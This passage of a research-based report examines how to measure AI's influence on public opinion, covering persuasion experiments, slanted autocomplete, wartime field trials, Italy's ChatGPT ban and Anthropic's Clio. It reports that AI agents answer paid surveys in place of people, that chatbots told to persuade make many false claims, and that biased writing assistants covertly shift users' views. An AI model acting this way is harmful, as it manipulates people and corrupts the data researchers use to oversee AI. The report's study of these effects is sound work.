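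Survey organisations disagree about whether there is a good defence. NORC's *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* argues that surveys are protected when they recruit people from verified home addresses instead of letting anyone sign up. NORC sells this kind of survey, but the argument is sound up to a point, because one operator cannot easily pose as a thousand households. But a verified address does not show who typed the answers, and a real participant could let an AI agent fill in the questionnaire to collect the payment. A company that sells fraud-detection software argues in Quirk's, a market research magazine, that monitoring respondents' devices can catch organised fraud. This would be less useful against a genuine participant using an AI agent on an ordinary laptop.

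The near-duplicate test would probably miss these agents too, since an operator can give each one a different personality. Checking answers against each other, as Spagat did, would also be less effective when an agent gives consistent answers.

False responses of this kind are especially damaging when monitoring AI's influence because they can look like that influence. Suppose public support for a policy stays at 50 percent, but AI agents answering surveys express support 80 percent of the time. If agents grow from 2 to 10 percent of respondents, measured support will rise from 50.6 to 53 percent. An analyst would see public opinion moving towards the answer that AI models usually give and might conclude that the models had persuaded people. Interviewing a random part of the sample in person would help to expose the error, but it is expensive and again depends on interviewers who might invent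 answers.

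## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

Surveys can show that people who use chatbots think differently from people who don't, but they rarely show why. Researchers can find out by choosing at random who is exposed to AI's influence, which nobody could do with wartime harm in Afghanistan. The larger experiments since 2023 have had more than 120,000 participants in total.

### How the experiments work

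Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. One group talks with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement. The control group might talk with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

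Suppose the AI group rises from 50 to 61 and the control group from 50 to 52. The effect is 9 points, not 11, because people who heard no argument also moved by 2. The control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the AI's argument, which a survey usually lacks. The 9 points are an average change in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

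Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and the first rating correlates with the last at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the unexplained standard deviation to 30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18. Researchers then need only 36 percent as many participants for the same precision. Some teams also question people again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

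### The largest studies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their payment, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly beat a generic message. However, the advantage of conversation in Hackenburg's study was only about 3 points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

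Lin and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could change support for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier elections. The effects in Canada and Poland were much larger, perhaps because most Americans already had firm views of Donald Trump. American participants talked with the chatbot for about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear in real political settings.

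*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as human advocates on video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with people typing in real time, including world champion debaters who had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

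| Study | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points on average, 15.2 among people who first disagreed | 36 to 42 percent left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Waldron and Science News | About 2,300 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Among opposing voters, 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US and about 10 elsewhere | Weaker but visible after a month (US) |
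| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 in the US | About 13 percentage points more support for a tuition policy | About 5 after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 4,055 in the UK | 12.9 points among those questioned again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

How much of an effect persists depends partly on how researchers measure it. Chen and colleagues' figures of 13 and 5, which are based on how many people supported one policy, imply that 38 percent of the effect remained. On an index that averaged three five-point questions about immigrants and college, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57 percent remained.

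The ten-month result is the most informative because it covers the longest period. The AI's effect was then 1.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3, so some of the effect probably survived, but most of it had gone. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that when an effect lasts for months, it is hard to explain it by participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear.

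Changing what people do may require different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI could change the behaviour of 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and found sizable effects. Citing that work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at producing political action. In their own donation experiment, AI raised the average gift from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

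### Which techniques matter

Researchers also assigned the models' methods at random, so they could compare many methods directly. The figures below come from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change to the AI | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
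| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people feared most, had the smallest effect on persuasion. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. In 2026 the researchers tested this by limiting an AI's messages to the length and speed of a debater's. The AI then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

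The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The later GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling a different model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims. Participants in the 2026 study hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

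OpenAI changed GPT-4o's later training without changing its name, and the model's persuasive effect rose by about 40 percent. This is a problem for anyone tracking influence over time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four leading models in November 2025 with 6,157 participants and found Grok 4 the least persuasive. All four developers have since released newer models, so that ranking may be out of date.

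### Slanted writing assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied unannounced influence, whereas the AI in the experiments above argued openly for a position. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested mostly favourable text, and others with one whose suggestions were mostly unfavourable. Independent judges found that the posts leaned towards the views in the suggestions, and the writers' answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

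Naaman, who worked on that study, then tested slanted autocomplete on the death penalty and other issues with Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Participants' views shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, equal to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is similar to the effects of open argument, although the topics and questions differed. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed views more than ready-written arguments did. The arguments' content therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers' explanation is that people were in effect writing the slanted views themselves, which can change what a person believes.

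*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. For example, someone with mixed feelings about social media might be offered four benefits, accept three, and never consider the costs. Such a writer could sincerely call the assistant reasonable. The study was not designed to prove cause, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. A search assistant could have the same effect, although these experiments did not test one.

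### Whether warnings help

Naaman's team warned participants either before or after they wrote, but neither warning prevented the shift. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning worked much better against chatbots that argued openly. They told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut opinion change by 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

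The 48 percent figure averages the percentage reductions for separate topics and strategies. People without a warning moved about 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that movement by about 2 points. The two averages weight the topics differently, but the comparison suggests that the reduction could be less than half. It could also be more, because the AI almost always argued against a participant's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. Some of the 8.4 points was probably this drift, which a warning could not have prevented.

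The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results. In a conversation, a warned person can treat each claim as an opponent's argument and look for what is missing. Autocomplete presents no visible opponent, and each accepted suggestion becomes the writer's own sentence. Giving the same warning before both tasks would test this explanation.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot identify itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Warnings can make a chatbot less persuasive even when it offers people better information than they have. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics using the consensus view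 of academic economists. It persuaded people less when they had heard that it was politically biased.

### What the experiments leave out

Random assignment gives good evidence that a conversation changed people's answers and that some techniques work better than others. It does not show how often such conversations happen outside a study, or in what circumstances.

Participants were mostly paid volunteers, and Chen and colleagues had difficulty recruiting anyone else. They advertised a political conversation with a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Most people already talk to chatbots for other reasons, but *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that political content makes up a minority of AI conversations and is mostly practical, such as requests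 for explanations, translations or drafts. In those conversations, the AI usually has no instructions to persuade. The 9.4 points measured in 2025 therefore show what a model can do when told to persuade, and probably overstate what it does by default.

Participants usually heard only one side, but in a real campaign both parties could use chatbots. Suppose an electorate is evenly split between Trump and Harris supporters, and every voter talks to the other side's chatbot. If the effects matched those Waldron reports, half would move 3.9 points towards Harris and half would move 1.5 points towards Trump. Voters would move about 2.7 points on average, but the net shift would be only 1.2 points towards Harris.

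The experiments also rarely follow what participants pass on to other people. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. Writers seemed more opinionated to readers when they had used AI. Another 8,798 readers found AI-assisted text more persuasive when the AI had distorted it more. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. A person can therefore pass on an AI's influence without changing their own mind.

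### From a laboratory effect to a population

A simple way to estimate the average shift in a whole population is to multiply three numbers:

effect of a conversation × share of people who have one × share of the effect that persists

As an illustration, if the effect is 10 points, 20 percent of people are exposed and 40 percent of the effect persists, the average shift is 10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.8 points. The effect and the persistence resemble experimental results, but the 20 percent is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

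| Changed assumption | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Everyone is exposed | 4.0 |
| 0.9 percent are exposed, as with the Meta advertisement | 0.04 |
| The effect is 2.7 points, as for US presidential candidates | 0.2 |
| 14 percent persists, as after about ten months | 0.3 |
| Conversations outside a study have 14 percent of the effect | 0.1 |
| Of those exposed, 60 percent hear one side and 40 percent the other | 0.2 |

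The share of people exposed matters most because it is the least certain. Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 experts about video advertisements, and the figure for conversations outside a study is the median of their guesses. Those guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent, and nobody knows whether chatbots would lose more or less of their effect outside a study than videos do.

An average shift of 0.8 points would be hard to detect in polls. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

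Conversation between people makes the average shift even harder to estimate. In the example, the exposed fifth of the population keeps a shift of 4 points and everyone else has none. Suppose that people then talk, and everyone moves halfway from their own view to the population's average. Exposed people end up 2.4 points from where they began and the others 0.4 points. The average shift is still 0.8 points, but the gap between the groups falls to 2 points. An analyst who assumed that unexposed people had not changed would estimate the average shift as 20 percent of 2, or 0.4 points, which is half the true figure. If people also passed on text that an AI had slanted, as in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the average shift could grow.

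### Do small effects add up?

Many researchers expect AI persuasion to have little effect on real campaigns. Rand, who co-authored several of these studies, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot "a high bar to clear". Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to digital messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness, so a slightly better argument may matter less than who hears it. Rival messages also partly cancel each other out, and most of the remaining effect fades within months.

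Costs are less clear. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would keep their full laboratory effect in the real world and videos only 1 percent of theirs, the experts' lowest guess. With the median guess of 14 percent, the video figure drops to about $7. Chen and colleagues had a good reason to choose 1 percent, since field experiments often find that campaigning has minimal effects. The same caution applies to chatbots, though, so the estimate doesn't show that they are cheaper.

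The case that persuasive effects accumulate is stronger for everyday assistants than for campaigns. People go to an assistant for help with their own tasks, so it doesn't have to compete for their attention. If most people in a country use the same assistant, there may be no equally popular rival with the opposite bias. Chen and colleagues think that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small bias repeated in billions of daily interactions can influence how people see social groups, but it does not measure any accumulation.

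*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to measuring slow influence. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They had a slight bias at first, which disappeared with practice. They then made 300 more judgements and saw a biased AI's answer each time. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and interacting with it made their own judgements more biased. This shows that people can learn a bias through repeated contact with an AI, but they have far less reason to defend a judgement about ambiguous faces than their views on abortion.

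The long-term effect of repeated persuasion depends on whether each shift fades completely. An assistant might move its user half a point in the same direction every month. If 60 percent of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83 points, however long the person uses it. But if 14 percent of each month's shift is permanent, the permanent part grows by 0.07 points a month and reaches 8.4 points in ten years.

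The British experiments are hard to reconcile with fading at a constant rate. If 60 percent of what was left disappeared every month, about 0.01 percent of the original effect would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 percent remained, with different models and issues but similar methods. Fading therefore seems to slow down, which makes accumulation more plausible. But the remainder may not be permanent. If it vanished after two years, the lasting part in the example would level off at about 1.7 points. The hundredth repetition of an argument may also move people much less than the first.

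The evidence better supports the expectation of small effects for a single campaign with organised opponents, but it does not yet favour either side for years of contact with one assistant. Month-long trials of ordinary chatbot use are a start, but a direct test would randomly assign people to 1, 5 or 20 conversations that lean the same way, then question them several times over the following year. If small effects add up, the group with 20 conversations should change its views the most, and the difference should last. Some participants should also have access to an assistant that leans the other way, to show how much of the effect it cancels. Researchers should also assign some whole groups of friends to the same number of conversations, to measure what spreads between them. They would need about 7,900 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points,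 even if first ratings still predicted final ones as well as in the earlier example. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants for nine such groups, but most participants took part for only a few minutes.

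## Field trials and natural experiments

An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot reproduce years of contact with an AI assistant. Researchers who study war faced a similar problem in measuring how policies changed real villages over years, and they used field trials and natural experiments. In a field trial, researchers choose at random who receives something in everyday life, then follow everyone for months or years. In a natural experiment, a rule or event happens to divide similar people or places almost at random. Both methods compare places that a policy reached with similar places that it did not, whereas official assessors in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan mostly asked whether conditions were improving.

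### A lottery among Afghan villages

The National Solidarity Programme, which began in 2003, was Afghanistan's largest development programme. Villagers elected a council of men and women by secret ballot, and the council chose projects such as wells, roads and generators. Each village received $200 per household, up to $60,000. Donors hoped that better services would win support for the government and weaken the Taliban.

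Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, followed 500 villages in ten districts. They matched similar villages and used a lottery to choose 250 that would start the programme in late 2007, while the other 250 waited until the study was over. Survey teams visited before the programme, after two years and after four years, and conducted more than 25,000 household interviews. The researchers also published their hypotheses and planned analyses before they received the final data, which made it harder to pick out the results that looked best.

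After two years, when most projects were unfinished and grant money was still being spent, people in the villages chosen for the programme had a higher opinion of many kinds of government official. After four years, nearly all the projects were complete, but most of this improvement in opinion had disappeared. Beath and colleagues infer that support depended more on regular services and contact with the people providing them than on completed projects such as wells. Some effects lasted. More villagers said they had voted in the 2010 parliamentary election, and men were more willing to accept women in public life. But an official who stopped measuring after two years would have greatly overestimated the programme's lasting effect on support for the government.

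The villagers' own reports showed no effect on attacks. In *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025) found that violence fell in interior regions but rose in villages near the Pakistani border. This analysis used US military incident reports, which may explain part of the contrast, but an average over all ten districts could also hide opposite effects.

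The American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025) gives the researchers' explanation. In the eight interior districts, most insurgents were local men who needed their neighbours for food, shelter and information. In the two border districts, many fighters came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they could attack projects without worrying about what villagers thought of them.

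This explanation is less secure than the effects themselves. The lottery chose villages, not districts, so the two border districts can differ from the other eight in many ways. *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, an earlier analysis of the same trial by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, reported that the programme had no effect where violence was already high. The researchers later tested initial violence as an explanation for the regional difference and rejected it.

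### Aid and violence in Iraq

American commanders in Iraq had a fund for local projects, which they spent where they thought it would help rather than at random. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, compared this spending with 168,730 recorded attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces. They had figures for 104 districts in every half-year from 2004 to 2008.

Commanders sent the aid money to the places with the most trouble. "Aid spending chased insurgency," as Bueno de Mesquita, Collins and colleagues (2020) put it in *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution for National Security*. The aid therefore looked harmful at first, with each extra dollar per resident associated with about 2.1 more attacks per 100,000 people.

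The solution was to compare changes within each district. In a made-up example, a quiet district gets $5 of aid per resident and has 20 attacks per 100,000 people, while a violent one gets $20 and has 100 attacks. Comparing the two would suggest that aid increases violence. In the next half-year nothing changes in the quiet district, but aid in the violent one rises to $30 and attacks fall to 84. Measured as a change within the district, the extra $10 is associated with 16 fewer attacks. This comparison removes the effect of anything that makes a district permanently more violent, and of any steady tendency of the local troops to report more incidents.

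With this method, each extra dollar per resident was associated with about one fewer attack per 100,000 people. Berman and colleagues found no reliable effect before 2007. The whole reduction came from 2007 and 2008, when each extra dollar was associated with 1.6 fewer attacks. By then, American troops had moved out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, where they may have learned more about what residents needed. Per dollar, projects of up to $50,000 were associated with six or seven times as large a reduction as bigger ones.

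Troop numbers and other conditions also changed in 2007. The researchers repeated the analysis without the nine Baghdad districts, where most of the extra troops went, and found much the same result. Other reconstruction spending, which also needed armed protection, showed no similar benefit. These checks make troop numbers an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out local truces, which could have both reduced attacks and made it safe enough to build. The Iraqi result is good evidence, but weaker than a lottery would have provided.

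### Bombing and the rounding rule

Planners in Vietnam used rounded versions of the revised hamlet scores, so they bombed hamlets just below a rounding threshold more often than almost identical ones just above it. Dell and Querubin used this arbitrary difference to estimate the bombing's effects.

The researchers first had to reconstruct scores that nobody had seen during the war. The computer had calculated 19 partial scores for each hamlet, rounded each one and then combined them. The researchers found the tables used in the calculation in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' original answers survived on computer tapes, probably only because lawyers had subpoenaed the tapes in a case involving IBM.

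From 1970 until the Americans withdrew, the share of months with strikes near people's homes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in hamlets just above. The average share was 26 percent. To estimate the effect of bombing, the researchers in essence divided the difference in an outcome by the difference in bombing. Their results imply that hamlets just below a threshold were about 4.6 points more likely to have a village guerrilla squad. Dividing 4.6 by 4.4 gives about 1.04 points for every extra point of bombing, so going from no bombing to the average amount raises the likelihood of a squad by 1.04 × 26, or about 27 points.

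| Outcome | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The insurgents' political branch is active | +25 |
| Insurgents attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The method works only if the hamlets on either side of a threshold were alike before the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that they mostly were, including in insurgent attacks on troops as far back as 1964. They also checked a 1969 pilot in which the computer calculated the scores but nobody circulated them. During the pilot, hamlets below a threshold were bombed no more than the others, which strongly suggests that the later difference in bombing came from the printed score.

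Dividing by a number as small as 4.4 magnifies mistakes. If the hamlets below the threshold were one point more likely to have a guerrilla squad for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be about six points too high. They were about 1.5 points more likely to have one beforehand, a gap that chance could easily produce. If that gap was real and lasted, it could account for 9 of the 27 points. But for the insurgents' political branch, the earlier gap was in the opposite direction, so this kind of error cannot explain the whole pattern, and the direction of the results is more certain than their exact size.

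Analysts still disagree about whether these scores could show who was winning, but the scores were good enough to measure the effects of bombing. Suppose that every adviser scored hamlets half a grade too high. A hamlet with a score of 3.49 should have had 2.99, and one with 3.51 should have had 3.01. The two hamlets are still alike, and planners still treated them differently. Random errors would also do little harm, since they would affect hamlets just below and just above 3.5 equally.

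Reporting errors would be a problem if they depended on the bombing itself, for instance if advisers reported more insurgents in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes. The researchers therefore checked military records and the villager surveys from the same years, which showed similar patterns. They also found little sign that bombing one village changed security in its neighbours.

Their estimate applies to hamlets that planners bombed because of the score. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the score, so the study cannot show whether those strikes helped.

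### Late answers that differed from place to place

All three studies appeared too late to guide the campaigns they examined. The Afghan team began work in late 2006, and the World Bank (2013) announced the results in September 2013, when the programme was already in its third phase. The regional analysis appeared in a journal four years after the Taliban retook the country. The Iraqi study came out in 2011, the year American forces left. The bombing estimates appeared in 2017, although they relied on data that American officials collected during the war.

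The results also do not transfer easily from one war to another. *Lessons From the Long War* (Griffiths, 2019) describes a study in the Philippines that compared villages just above and just below a poverty line. Those below it qualified for a development programme, and annual casualties there were 85 to 110 percent higher. The study's design is as strong as the Vietnamese one, but supporters of aid would have expected the opposite result. One possible reason is that insurgents attack projects they think will weaken the insurgency. Adams, a former Special Forces officer, found that larger projects in Afghanistan under the same kind of commanders' fund may also have been associated with more violence.

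A trial of one chatbot in one country will probably be just as hard to generalise, and the chatbot may have changed a great deal before the results appear.

### Chatbot use over four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known long trial of chatbot use. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

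Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and participants also spent less time with other people. The researchers could not say whether ChatGPT was responsible, because everyone in the study used it. Holidays or the change of season might have had the same effect.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so, as with the Gallup survey of young people, loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

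The comparison between voice and text looks safer because the researchers assigned people to each at random. Voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, a tiny difference. But this estimate adjusts for time spent, which partly undoes the random assignment. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and to the text version for 4.4, so comparing people who each spent six minutes matches typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for time, would avoid this problem.

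Fang and colleagues also did not measure dependence or problematic use until participants had used the chatbot for a week. Their baseline would have included any dependence that developed in the first few days.

None of the main outcomes concerned political or factual beliefs. Trials that have people use a chatbot for weeks and then measure their beliefs or civic behaviour seem to be very rare. Two studies from 2026 measured political outcomes, but each used a single conversation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that either confirmed or defied their expectations of the two parties, and questioned them again at least a month later. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measured support for democratic norms before and after a dialogue that typically lasted 16 minutes. A follow-up after a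 month can show whether the effect of one conversation lasts, but not what effect a month of conversations would have.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI cut off access for users in Italy while people in neighbouring countries kept theirs. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used this difference in access to study more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared changes in Italy with changes in Austria and France over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out.

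They report that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure refers to the chance that a programmer with a listed organisation released new software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Three other measures of these programmers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any of the four measures for programmers without a listed organisation. The productivity finding is therefore weak, because eight independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about a third of the time even if the suspension had no effect.

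The evidence that people got around the ban is more relevant to monitoring. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. People in Italy therefore had access to some AI tools throughout the ban.

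*Beyond Code* (2025) improves on the design by also studying what happened when access returned. An effect that appears with a ban and reverses when the ban ends is less likely to be a coincidence. But all three studies concern programming, and the suspension would have been a poor test of effects on beliefs. Suppose one in ten Italian adults used ChatGPT, half of those users got around the ban, and a month without it shifted the beliefs of each of the others by half a point on a 100-point scale. The national average would have changed by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points, far too little to detect in any poll.

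A more basic difficulty is also that taking a chatbot away does not undo what people have already learned from it. A change in someone's view of immigration over two years of use will probably last through a month without access. The problem is worse with outages, which usually last hours. They are better suited to measuring how much an institution relies on AI. A welfare office that normally drafts its letters with a chatbot might send fewer during an outage, or explain its refusals differently.

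Staggered releases are more promising for studying beliefs because they add exposure instead of removing it. If a company launches a product in one country six months before another, researchers can compare how opinion changes in each. However, companies don't choose the order at random. They may start with richer or less regulated countries, where opinion might already have been changing differently. Researchers should check that opinion in the two countries had followed similar trends for several years before the launch, and whether people in the second country were using a rival product in the meantime.

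### When nearly everyone uses AI

All these designs need a comparison group, which is becoming harder to find. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey of 1,000 people split evenly between AI users and non-users can estimate the difference between the two groups' average opinions with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. If 95 percent of the people surveyed use AI, the margin rises to 8.5 points because only 50 are non-users.

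A larger survey could fix that, but the remaining non-users would still be unusual. They may be very old, very poor or strongly opposed to AI, and any of these could affect their political views. They also read news articles, letters and posts that other people wrote with AI, so they are only less exposed than users. Comparing the two groups would miss any influence that reaches both.

Spillover can distort even a properly randomised trial. Imagine two Afghan villages with ten attacks each. A programme in one of them makes insurgents move three of their attacks to the other, so the villages now have seven and thirteen. A researcher would find six fewer attacks in the village with the programme, although the total is still twenty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a real case of displacement after American airports installed metal detectors. Hijackings fell by more than half, but other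 kinds of hostage-taking rose by almost the same amount.

Spillover can also hide an effect. The Afghan researchers counted incidents up to 15 kilometres from each village, according to the American Economic Association. If a village with the programme was five kilometres from one without it, about four fifths of the area around each would overlap. Any attack in the overlap would count for both villages, making them look more alike than they were. Opinions probably behave more like this second case, since users pass on some of the influence to the people researchers compare them with.

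### Designs that keep a comparison group

In a *random encouragement* study, researchers offer a random half of participants something that makes them use AI more, such as a free subscription or training. They then compare everyone who got the offer, including those who didn't take it up, with everyone who did not. This doesn't require anyone to go without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang that did something similar with uncensored internet access in China. Giving people tools to get round censorship did not by itself lead them to seek out less censored information. When the researchers also encouraged people to use the tools, participants' knowledge and political beliefs changed.

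Suppose that 60 percent of people without the offer use an assistant every day, compared with 75 percent of those with it, and that average opinion differs by 0.3 points. If the offer affects opinion only by increasing use, the effect on the people it turned into daily users is 0.3/0.15, or 2 points. But detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 56,000 people in each group, under the same assumptions that gave 7,900 for a difference of 0.8. This estimate of 2 points applies only to people whose habits the offer changed, not to those who would have used AI every day anyway.

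*Assignment by town or school* deals better with spillover, because most of the people who influence one another end up in the same group. A trial could give a free assistant to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. It could also vary the share who receive it, say a quarter in some towns and three quarters in others. If the views of people who received nothing moved more in the towns where three quarters had the assistant, the influence must have spread.

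This also requires more people, because residents of one town tend to resemble each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people questioned in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. With 200 people per town and a ρ of just 0.02, the factor is about 5. The 7,900 people per group become about 39,500, spread over roughly 200 towns. Friendships that cross town boundaries, especially online, would still let some influence through.

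*Delayed release of features* may be the most practical design once almost everyone uses AI. A company adding long-term memory to its chatbot could release it in a random half of regions and make the others wait a year. The Afghan trial used a similar delay. The delay is easier to justify because everyone gets the feature eventually, but researchers will miss any effect that takes longer than a year to appear. They would also measure only the effect of adding memory, not the chatbot's overall influence. Researchers should question people both during the year and at its end, since the Afghan villagers' views of their government looked so different after two years and after four.

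Companies may also create natural experiments without meaning to. Suppose a chatbot estimates each user's age and switches to a more restricted version whenever the estimate is below 18. Users with estimates of 17.9 and 18.1 would be nearly identical, so comparing them could show what the restrictions do, even if the estimates were often wrong. To make this comparison possible, the company would need to keep the exact estimates, the rule it applied and the date of every change to that rule, not just which version each user received.

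## Usage logs and traces in public text

Field trials take years, but AI companies already hold records of people's conversations with their chatbots. Much of what people later write and say is public, so anyone can search it for signs of AI. Surveys rely on people noticing that AI has influenced them, a serious weakness that neither of these sources shares. But both sources provide only indicators of what people believe.

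### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study users' conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software then groups similar answers into clusters, and another model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts see the summaries but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

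Clio's models have instructions to leave out private information when they describe conversations and summarise clusters. The system also discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private details. Anthropic found no private data in the final clusters when it audited a run on 5,000 conversations. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy and judged its filters insufficient.

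Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. It put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. However, topics are relatively easy to identify, as schools were for the advisers in Vietnam. Software may be good at recognising a chat about immigration but much worse at judging whether the chat distorted the user's view of immigration.

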